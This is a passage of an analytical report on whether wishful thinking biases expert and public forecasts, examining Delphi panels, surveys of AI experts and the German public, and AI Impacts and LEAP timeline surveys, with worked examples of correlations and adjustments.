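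Desirability had a correlation of 0.33 with the rating for 2021 and 0.43 with the rating for 2030. Kauffeld and colleagues call both ratings probabilities, but the first describes the present. Someone who gives hybrid meetings 60% for 2021 is reporting on workplaces she knows. Hope about the future can hardly explain why people who liked a practice also said that it was already common. They may have viewed their workplaces too favorably, or they may have liked the practice because they had seen it work. Some people may also use the high end of every scale, which would produce a positive correlation too.

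In the study's published averages for each scenario, people wanted 19 of the scenarios and did not want the other 16. They rated the two groups as equally common in 2021, at about 35% each, but for 2030 they expected 67% for the wanted scenarios and 47% for the unwanted ones. Across the 35 scenarios, average desirability has a correlation of about 0.1 with the average rating for 2021 and about 0.8 with the one for 2030. The study's figure of 0.33 for 2021 is higher, so it must come largely from differences between people rather than between scenarios.

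The choice of scenarios may partly explain why participants expected so much more growth in the things they wanted, a pattern that looks like wishful thinking. Several of the wanted scenarios involved technology that was rare in 2021, so it had plenty of room to spread. Participants expected meetings supported by AI, for example, to rise from 6% to 56%. Many of the unwanted scenarios described strains that the pandemic had already made common, such as individual overload, which participants expected to fall from 57% to 50%. Employers can reduce overload, so expecting a decline was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also expected unwelcome technology to spread, with performance evaluation by algorithm rising from 12% to 40%.

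### Four explanations for the correlation

The simplest explanation is wishful bias, but people could also come to like what they expect. A doctor who has decided that empathic machines are inevitable may start to rate them as less bad, and this would not affect her forecast. Krizan and Windschitl note that measuring preferences and expectations several times can help separate the two explanations, but that few researchers have done so. A Delphi panel that collected both ratings in every round would provide such data. If the doctor's probability rose after one round and her value rating rose in the next, her expectation probably changed her preference.

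An expert's knowledge can affect both the likelihood and the desirability they report. The football study's strongest correlation, the 0.60 for remote training, may be an example. Academics gave this projection an average probability of 55%, compared with less than 40% among people who worked for clubs, and they also rated it significantly more desirable. Perhaps the academics were wishful, or the club staff were hostile to a change in their own work. But the two groups also had different knowledge, since academics may have read research on remote training, while club staff knew how players behave unsupervised. An analyst who adjusted the forecasts to remove their correlation with desirability would also remove some of that knowledge.

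Finally, the organisers' choice of projections can create a correlation between likelihood and desirability even if every panellist is unbiased. In *Drugs foresight 2020*, the panel thought new synthetic drugs were likely to become much more common, which it did not want, and thought new legislation was unlikely to considerably reduce designer drugs, which it did want. A list of projections like these would produce a negative correlation. If the organisers had instead listed promising treatments and disasters that existing safeguards make rare, the same experts could have produced a positive one. Comparing different people's ratings of a single projection avoids this problem but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

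These explanations apply wherever experts rate both likelihood and desirability, including in surveys of AI experts. Whether to adjust a forecast depends on which explanation is correct.

### When an adjustment helps and when it does harm

In a hypothetical panel, five doctors estimate the probability that AI will provide empathic care by 2040, under an agreed rule for deciding whether it has, and rate how much they want it from −3 to 3. Each additional rating point is associated with a probability 10 percentage points higher. To adjust for desirability, the analyst subtracts 10 percentage points from a doctor's estimate for each rating point above zero and adds 10 for each rating point below zero.

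| Doctor | Value rating | Stated probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 30% | 40% |
| B | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| D | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| E | 3 | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 1 | 50% | 40% |

One possibility is that all five doctors have read the same evidence, which supports 40%, and their forecasts differ from that figure only because of their wishes. Doctor E would then have added 30 points because she would love to see such a machine, and doctor A would have taken off 10 because she dislikes the idea. In this case, the adjustment recovers the 40%. If that is the true chance, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 for the panel's average of 50% to 0.24 for the adjusted forecast.

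The table could show the same numbers if nobody were biased but the doctors had read different numbers of trials. Suppose four good trials exist, and each justifies adding 10 points to a starting probability of 30%. Each trial also describes grateful patients, so reading it makes a doctor want the machine one step more. Doctor A has read none of the trials and doctor E has read all four. The right answer is now 70%, which only doctor E gives. The panel's average was already too low, and the adjustment lowers it further, which raises its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.30. The adjustment also changes the best-informed doctor's forecast the most, from 70% to 40%.

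In this example, the harm from a mistaken adjustment is larger than the benefit from a correct one, but that depends on the numbers chosen. More generally, the analyst cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is true. If the doctors had made unbiased forecasts and then come to like what they expected, there would again be no bias to remove, and the adjustment would wrongly lower the average by 10 points.

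The analyst also has to decide which value rating to treat as unbiased. The table uses 0, or neutral. If she used the panel's average rating of 1 instead, the adjustment would bring all five doctors to 50% and leave the average unchanged. This would remove the disagreement between the doctors without correcting any bias they share. If all five had given a value rating of 3, she would have no differences in desirability to estimate an adjustment from, however wishful the panel was. Corrections fitted on a panel's past errors avoid this problem, but they require forecasts that have already resolved.

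The ministry could learn more by giving all five doctors a summary of the four trials and asking them again. If differences in knowledge caused the correlation, doctors A to D should move towards 70%. If wishes caused it, the gaps should mostly remain, although a wishful doctor may also read the summary selectively. Ordinary Delphi feedback already does a little of this, because panellists share their reasons between rounds. The weakening that Ecken and colleagues observed could therefore mean that panellists became less wishful, or that they came to share more knowledge.

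## AI experts and the public rating likelihood and value together

The Delphi panels and the remote-work survey dealt mostly with subjects other than AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) collected likelihood and value ratings for AI. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years, from diagnosing illnesses to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of these, chosen at random, only once and without seeing anyone else's answers.

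Participants rated each development on six-point scales. The likelihood scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen". For the value rating, participants had to assume that the development came true and rate it from negative to positive. They also rated how useful each development would be and how risky it would be for them personally. Brauner and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

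The likelihood ratings are written as percentages, but they show where the average answer fell between "will not happen" and "will happen". A rating of +8% means that the average answer was slightly closer to "will happen", and there is no reliable way to convert it into a probability. A respondent who ticks the box next to "will happen" might have 65% in mind, or 95%. Nobody can calculate a Brier score or a median date from such answers, but they show which developments people think are more likely than others, and whether those are the ones people want.

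On average, the experts gave higher likelihood ratings than the public (+25.2% vs. +12.7%) and higher value ratings (−4.0% vs. −19.7%). They also saw less risk and more benefit. Wishful bias could produce these differences, but so could the experts' knowledge, or the tendency of people who expect a lot from AI to work in it. Correlations within each group are more informative because they compare experts with other experts.

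### Who answered, and how fast

Brauner and colleagues emailed about 450 AI researchers, including some from their own networks, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 experts in the final sample, 77 lived in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands. Half had worked on AI for five years or less. Only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". The results may therefore not hold for leading researchers. The public sample is more representative, since a survey company recruited it to resemble the German population.

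AI experts are optimistic in the United States as well as in Germany. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes an American survey of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects in nearly every area. This supports the finding that experts rate AI's value higher on average than the public does, but it doesn't show whether the American experts' hopes were related to their forecasts.

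Speed is a bigger concern, because half the participants gave 75 ratings and answered questions about themselves in less than ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. The public gave AI destroying humanity an average value of −43.4%, slightly better than the −45.5% it gave AI deciding on hiring, promotions and dismissals. Anyone who thought about both would be very unlikely to rank them that way. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured emotional reactions more than careful judgments. Feelings probably influenced these likelihood ratings more than they would influence a forecast that someone had spent an hour on, so any link between likelihood and value may be stronger here.

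### Two kinds of correlation

Brauner and colleagues correlated likelihood and value ratings in two ways. They compared people by averaging each person's ratings over the developments that person saw, and compared developments by averaging each development's ratings over the people who rated it. The squared correlation, shown here in brackets, is the share of the variance in one rating that the other accounts for.

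| Comparison | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.393 (15%) | 0.039 (0.2%) |
| Between developments | 0.272 (7%) | 0.054 (0.3%) |

Among experts, those who are keener on AI's future also tend to expect more of it to happen. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, an expert who likes these developments more than the median expert does has about a 63% chance of also expecting more of them to happen than the median expert does. For a member of the public, the figure is 51%, barely above the 50% expected if the two ratings were unrelated.

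Comparing developments shows whether a group gives higher likelihood ratings to the ones it likes best, which is a separate question from whether people who give higher value ratings also give higher likelihood ratings. Suppose one doctor rates every development 30 points higher than her colleague, for both likelihood and value. Comparing the two doctors would show a strong link between likelihood and value, even if neither thought good developments were likelier than bad ones. Conversely, a panel whose members all shared the same hopes could show a strong link between developments but none between people.

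The difference between experts and the public is much better supported for people than for developments. For people, the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, at 0.23 to 0.54 for experts and −0.02 to 0.10 for the public. For developments, they overlap widely, at 0.04 to 0.48 for experts and −0.18 to 0.28 for the public.

The correlation across developments also depends on which ones are listed. In the study's published averages, removing two items, AI destroying humanity and AI considering humans a threat, lowers the experts' correlation from 0.27 to 0.17. Removing only the misuse of AI by criminals instead raises it to 0.35. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of developments could have created false correlations, but argue that this would not affect differences between people. They are mostly right, but people who happened to be shown several developments that are both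 popular and likely would have high averages on both ratings.

Neither correlation directly tests for wishful bias. A better test would check whether the experts who want a given development more also think it more likely. On average, only about 25 experts rated each development, too few to say much about any single one, but together the experts supplied nearly 1,800 pairs of ratings. The data are public, so an analyst could run this test and also check whether the link holds among experts with similar experience. Even then, as with the Delphi panels, a correlation would not prove that wanting a development led experts to think it more likely.

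### Why the public's hopes and forecasts look unrelated

The public's feelings about AI seem to affect their forecasts, even though their ratings of likelihood and value have a correlation of almost zero. People who saw more risk in AI tended to expect more of the developments to happen (a correlation of 0.21), and so did people who saw more benefit (0.14). But seeing risk lowered people's value ratings, while seeing benefit raised them, so the two tendencies largely cancel out in the correlation between likelihood and value.

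Based on the published correlations, risk and benefit together account for an estimated 18% of the differences in expectation among members of the public, compared with 0.2% for value alone. For experts, the figures are about 24% and 15%. The gap between experts and the public is therefore much smaller than it appears from the correlations with value alone (0.393 for experts and 0.039 for the public). Experts differ mainly in that their expectations were more closely tied to benefit (0.40) than to risk (0.14).

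The public's pattern could mean that fear, like hope, can make an event seem more likely. A simpler explanation is that people who think AI will be powerful expect it to do more of everything, good and bad. Or some people may give high ratings on every scale. An analyst who recorded only likelihood and value would miss these explanations and might conclude that the public's forecasts needed no correction.

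A smaller survey also found no clear link between likelihood and value among non-experts. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) surveyed 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, most of them young and well educated, about the same 71 developments. Across participants, the correlation between likelihood and value was −0.21 in the Chinese group and 0.02 in the German group, neither statistically significant. In the Chinese group, people who rated the developments as more likely also tended to rate them as riskier, with a correlation of 0.65. The participants came from the researchers' personal networks, and groups this small could easily fail to show a moderate link between likelihood and value.

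### Where experts and the public disagree

Experts and the public rated the same developments, so comparing their ratings item by item removes some of the effect of how the researchers chose the list. In the published averages, experts typically rated likelihood 12 points higher than the public did, and value 15 points higher. The gap in likelihood tended to be larger where the gap in value was larger, with a correlation of 0.42 across the 71 developments. For example, experts were 60 points more positive than the public about AI acting according to moral concepts, and rated its likelihood 43 points higher.

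Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could the experts' greater knowledge, as on the Delphi panels. Chance probably also exaggerates the correlation. Only about 25 experts rated each development, so a few enthusiasts who happened to be assigned the same one could raise both its average likelihood and its average value.

### Empathy compared with humour, morals and responsibility

One of the 71 developments is close to the question the health ministry asked its doctor. Participants rated whether, in ten years, AI "has the ability to recognize, understand and empathize with emotions". Four others also concern qualities people usually think of as human.

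| In ten years, AI … | Experts' likelihood | Experts' value | Public's likelihood | Public's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognises, understands and empathises with emotions | +8.1% | +13.1% | −3.7% | −14.8% |
| is humorous | +44.4% | +32.3% | −18.0% | +9.6% |
| acts according to moral concepts | +11.1% | +46.3% | −32.1% | −13.6% |
| has a sense of responsibility | −30.2% | +6.7% | −40.7% | −15.4% |
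| has its own consciousness | −51.7% | −22.6% | −10.7% | −37.1% |

The experts were mildly in favour of empathic AI and thought it slightly more likely than not, while the public was mildly against it and thought it slightly unlikely. Each group thought the outcome it preferred was the more likely one. But the likelihood ratings are only 12 points apart, and an average of about 25 experts' ratings could be off by 20 points or more through chance. The 28-point gap in value is harder to attribute to chance. So the two groups probably feel differently about empathic AI, but it is unclear whether they disagree about when it will come.

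The item also combines three abilities that AI could gain at very different times. Software can recognise an emotion by matching a face or a voice to a label, whereas empathising may require feelings. If the experts were thinking mostly of software that labels emotions, they would find the item more likely and less disturbing than people who imagined a machine with feelings. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, so the wording may have had slightly different connotations for each group.

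Participants were more favourable to a milestone that described what AI would do, which was to act as a conversation partner in elderly care. Both groups liked the idea and expected it to happen. The experts gave it +65.4% for likelihood and +29.5% for value, and the public gave it +34.0% and +18.1%. The public had disliked the idea of AI with empathy, even though a companion for an old person might seem to need some. A ministry would probably get a less emotional answer by asking about a service AI would provide than about a quality it would have. One drawback of asking AI researchers is that they may know little about patients, and most clinicians in surveys have been more doubtful about empathic machines.

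The other qualities fit wishful bias less well. The public gave almost the same value to empathy, moral conduct and a sense of responsibility, between −13.6% and −15.4%, but its likelihood ratings for them ranged from −3.7% to −40.7%. Something other than desirability must explain that spread. Humour is the only one of the five qualities that the public liked, yet the public rated it less likely than empathy. The experts wanted moral AI more than funny AI but thought funny AI much more likely. The experts may have had good reason, because people can recognise a joke but disagree about what moral conduct requires.

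### Developments that people dislike but expect

Ratings of AI consciousness are the clearest evidence against wishful bias. The public disliked the idea more than the experts did, yet rated it 41 points more likely. If people mainly denied what they disliked, the public should have rated it less likely than the experts did. The public could have rated it higher because they were alarmed, had seen films and news stories about conscious machines, or knew less about how AI works.

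The public gave the destruction of humanity a much higher likelihood rating than the experts did, at −19.8% against −76.0%, though still on the "will not happen" side of the scale. It was among the dozen developments that the public disliked most, but the experts disliked it far more, at −80.8% against −43.4%. The experts' very low likelihood rating could therefore reflect either expertise or an unwillingness to believe something terrible about their own field.

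Experts expected other things they disliked. They rated the misuse of AI by criminals as the most likely of all 71 developments (+90.5%) and gave it the lowest value (−92.1%). They also expected AI to supervise people's behaviour in public (+70.8%) and to favour certain groups of people (+66.7%), and they disliked both. Among the public, criminal misuse was the most disliked development and the second most expected, just behind self-driving cars.

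These examples show that people don't simply predict what they want, but a weaker bias could still be present. The experts rated 29 of the 33 developments they valued positively on average as more likely than not, compared with 22 of the 38 they valued negatively. The average likelihood was +36% for the developments they liked and +15% for those they disliked. Wishful thinking could explain some of that difference, while strong evidence, such as crimes that people were already committing with AI, kept the ratings of some unwelcome developments high.

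Outcomes will provide a better test, but not for several years. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers surveyed people mainly in early 2023, so the ten years end in about 2033. If experts are wishful, the developments they liked should happen less often than the disliked ones they rated equally likely. To check this, someone will have to decide which of the 71 developments have happened, and the survey came with no resolution criteria. A judge could probably write a reasonable rule afterwards for self-driving cars, but for empathy they would first have to choose between recognising emotions and feeling them, without knowing which each participant had in mind.

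## Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates

Brauner and colleagues' experts rated how likely each development was within ten years, but nobody can turn those ratings into dates. AI Impacts has asked researchers for dates since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first edition was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. The best-known result of the 2023 edition is a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. Calculating that date took several steps, and a different wording of the question produced a date of 2116.

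### From three answers to one date

For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people and offered each $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The 2,778 who responded were 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 edition covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

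The survey covered four occupations and 39 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only a few of these. For each task, the survey asked when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. It also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone known in the survey as high-level machine intelligence. A separate question asked when machines could do the same for every occupation.

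Suppose that a researcher who works on speech recognition gets the task question in October 2023. She says there is a 10% chance within 3 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 65. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to her three points. They use gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches over time. A curve that fits her answers well is

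Probability within t years = 1 − e^(−t/29)

This gives 9.8%, 49.8% and 89.4% at her three points. It also gives probabilities for years she didn't mention, such as 29% by 2033 and 75% by 2063.

The team then averaged the respondents' curves. Her curve gives 50% for 2043, so if two colleagues' curves give 90% and 4% for that year, the average is 48%. Repeating this for every year produces a curve for the whole group, and the year it reaches 50% is the group's median date. When a respondent wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years, so people who thought a milestone impossible still counted. However, every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so none can represent a researcher who sees a 20% chance that the milestone is never reached.

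| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then came forward 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The wider range of conferences in the 2023 survey doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave almost the same date as the others.

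AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues, reviewing the field in early 2026, still cited 2047 as the result of the latest large expert survey. That date reflects what researchers thought in late 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

### How much the arithmetic matters

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the result depended on the method. The gamma curves fitted to each respondent's answers sometimes misrepresented them badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. More flexible curves that matched all three of a respondent's points hardly changed the group's forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

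The method of averaging made more difference. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2%, 17% and 80% for the same year. Their mean is 20% and their median is 2%. Answers to the occupation question were about this lopsided for 2040 and 2060, with most near zero and a few very high. For later years the pattern reversed, so a group forecast based on medians starts lower and ends higher than one based on means, which makes it look more confident even though the researchers' answers are the same.

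Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation questions, arguing that they ask about essentially the same event.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The combined forecast includes all the disagreement in the other two, but its range is the narrowest of the three because medians give little weight to extreme answers. The researchers disagreed a lot, with the middle half of them giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

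The case for combining the questions is that readers otherwise choose whichever date suits them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the task forecast, and one gave both. This small sample suggests that articles tend to report the task forecast, which is the earlier of the two. A weakness of the combined date, 2073, is that it is a compromise between very different answers to the two questions.

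### Wording can move a date by decades

Grace and colleagues randomly gave half the respondents fixed-probability questions, which asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got fixed-year questions, which asked how likely a milestone was by given times (10, 20 and 40 years for the task question). The median forecast for when AI could do every task was 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) with fixed years, which suggests that the wording affected the answers.

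The gap also appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. When asked for the year matching a fixed probability, the typical researcher gave the task milestone a 50% chance within 20 years. When asked for the probability by a fixed year, the typical researcher gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

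The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Researchers were assigned to the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. However, only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

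For comparison with these gaps, wishful bias of the size measured in laboratory studies would shift the answers by roughly 7 percentage points. In those studies, which covered contests and similar events, wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by about 0.20 standard deviations. In the fixed-year version of the task question, the middle 70% of answers for 20 years ahead ranged from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 34 points. If hope had raised the published probability for every year by 7 points, the unbiased median date would be about 2055 instead of 2047. If dislike had lowered it by the same amount, the unbiased date would be about 2043.

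A bias of that size would move the date about half as much as asking about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities, and far less than asking about tasks rather than occupations. Researchers may care more about AI than laboratory participants cared about a small prize, so their bias could be larger. Football fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite team. If hope had added that much to the researchers' forecast, the unbiased date would be in the mid-2070s. But 19 points is probably too high, because the fans gave yes-or-no predictions, which are more open to bias than probabilities.

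Wording affects answers, so it is hard to detect wishful bias by comparing panels unless they answered the same version of a question. Wishes might also contribute to the gap between formats, since fixed-probability questions require naming a date, which is closer to making a prediction than to judging a likelihood. If so, the gap should be larger among researchers who expect AI to turn out well. An analyst could check this using the survey's public, anonymised data.

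### Asking the same researchers again

Surveying new people each time makes it unclear whether anyone has changed their mind. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and could match the answers of 49 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Their median date for AI to do every task was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it gives no sign that the researchers were growing more impatient or hopeful.

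Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group about an easier milestone, machines outperforming the median paid worker on 90% of economically relevant tasks. The group's median date was 2060. The 2016 respondents, whose milestone covered every task, had a median date of 2058 under the same method of analysis. The easier definition should have made the date earlier but had no visible effect, whereas the change from tasks to occupations, which arguably should have made little difference, moved the date by decades.

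The new group did give earlier dates for nearer milestones. The forecast for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys got earlier dates. But researchers who gave early dates for these milestones didn't reliably give early dates for human-level AI. They may not have based their long-range forecasts on nearer steps, in which case their general attitudes to AI could have influenced those forecasts more.

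The format of the question also mattered in 2019. Zhang and colleagues report that fixed-probability questions led to timelines 57% shorter than fixed-year questions did, but their estimate is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to timelines about 43% shorter. They caution that none of their statistical predictors of timelines would remain significant after correcting for the number they tested, but the direction of the effect matches all three editions of AI Impacts' survey.

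In 2023, Grace and colleagues also tried to derive a date from researchers' experience. They asked how long each person had worked in an area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a researcher says that the area covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the task question than to the 93 years from the occupation question. Wishful thinking may affect judgments of past progress less than predictions of a future date, though a hopeful researcher could still exaggerate how far her area has come.

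### Who chooses AI, and who answers the survey

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might give dates that are too early, because the field attracts people who expect fast progress. AI Impacts argues that this selection bias is roughly no larger than the gaps between different groups' forecasts, which expertise may partly explain. The gap is two decades within AI research and several decades between AI researchers and people outside the field, although the data on outsiders are thin. The bias matters because insiders make most of the forecasts. In AI Impacts' records, 80% of surveys targeted researchers in AI or artificial general intelligence.

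Selecting people who expect fast progress is different from selecting people who want it. Someone may go into AI safety research because she expects dangerous machines soon and hopes she is wrong. Including her in a panel would make its average date earlier. A correction for wishful bias assumes that people date unwanted events too late, so it would move her date even earlier.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. To reduce this problem, Grace and colleagues described the subject only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents and sent several reminders. They also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Women and highly cited researchers were also under-represented.

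These imbalances probably had little effect on the dates, because most of the characteristics the team checked weren't significantly associated with them. The main exception was where people had studied. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and they were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Reweighting the answers to correct for this would move the average date less than a year earlier. The team couldn't check whether people with strong hopes or fears were more likely to respond, but AI Impacts points out that only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

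Surveys that anyone can join may attract a very different group. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous open survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That milestone excludes physical work, which probably accounts for some of the 17-year difference from AI Impacts' 2047. Self-selection may also contribute, because people who choose to spend time on a site about rapid AI progress are likely to expect it.

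### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts in the second survey included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. The other 157 were economists and think-tank researchers, who are less likely to have chosen their careers because they expected rapid progress in AI.

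In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, they gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

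The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the second forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, and their median date was 2047. Panellists may take time to agree that a system qualifies, so both groups' dates could be later than the ones they would give for the capability itself.

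Another 2026 survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own performance on a forecasting benchmark, a question in which they have an obvious stake. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to calling their forecasts "bullish" and said that the Forecasting Research Institute's full report gave a very different picture from its summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it also has a stake. The panel's later survey on catastrophic risks, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, a date that may depend more on politics than on technology.

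For the panel's most disputed question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panellists could not choose "less than this", and the descriptions might have made rapid progress seem more normal to them than it otherwise would have.

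One of the panel report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose the slow scenario. Some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. This reply addresses the complaint about missing options but not the one about influence. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give some panellists a version with a slower scenario and compare their answers with those of the other panellists.

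The other objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens. The average share she expects is 60%, but the most likely share is 100%, and she could reasonably report either. The report's author defended treating the answers as probabilities, arguing that predicting other people's judgments is an established method and lets the institute reward accuracy. The institute later revised the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The revision was justified because nobody can tell which of the two numbers each expert gave.

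### Whether forecasters want the milestone

In AI Impacts' survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five outcomes of machines surpassing humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They also asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current pace and 39% faster progress. The survey had no question about whether respondents wanted a particular milestone, such as AI that writes bestsellers. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about outcomes, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years.

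A translator might think AI translation good for the world and still hope it comes after she retires, so judgments of whether a milestone is good for humanity only roughly measure whether researchers want it. They still allow a rough check on whether hopes affect forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while their median date for AI doing every task moved by only one year. By 2023, the date had moved 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the probability hadn't changed. Hopes evidently didn't drive these changes, though they could still explain some of the differences between researchers in the same year.

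In the panel's 2026 survey, the groups that were more optimistic about AI also gave earlier dates, which is the pattern wishful bias would produce. Almost 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. Asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the superforecasters gave a median date of 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037. This is weak evidence because there are only three groups, and knowledge is a plausible alternative explanation because the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy.

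AI researchers' dislike of being replaced may have affected when they expected their own jobs to be automated. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper by about 2042. But they expected AI researchers' work to be fully automated later than that of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, and even later than they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. This might be wishful thinking, or they might know more about the difficulties of their own work than about those of a surgeon's. Asking surgeons to date the automation of both jobs would help separate these explanations, because if each group puts its own job last, they can't both be right.

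## Forecasts scored against what happened

Nobody will know for years whether AI researchers are wrong to predict that their own jobs will be automated last, but many older AI forecasts can already be checked. The direction of their errors is a rough test for wishful bias. If experts want AI to advance quickly and this affects their forecasts, milestones should tend to arrive later than forecast. For most of the forecasts made since 2022 that people have checked, the milestones arrived earlier.

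### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Many of these dates were vague, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Predictions often differed by 50 years.

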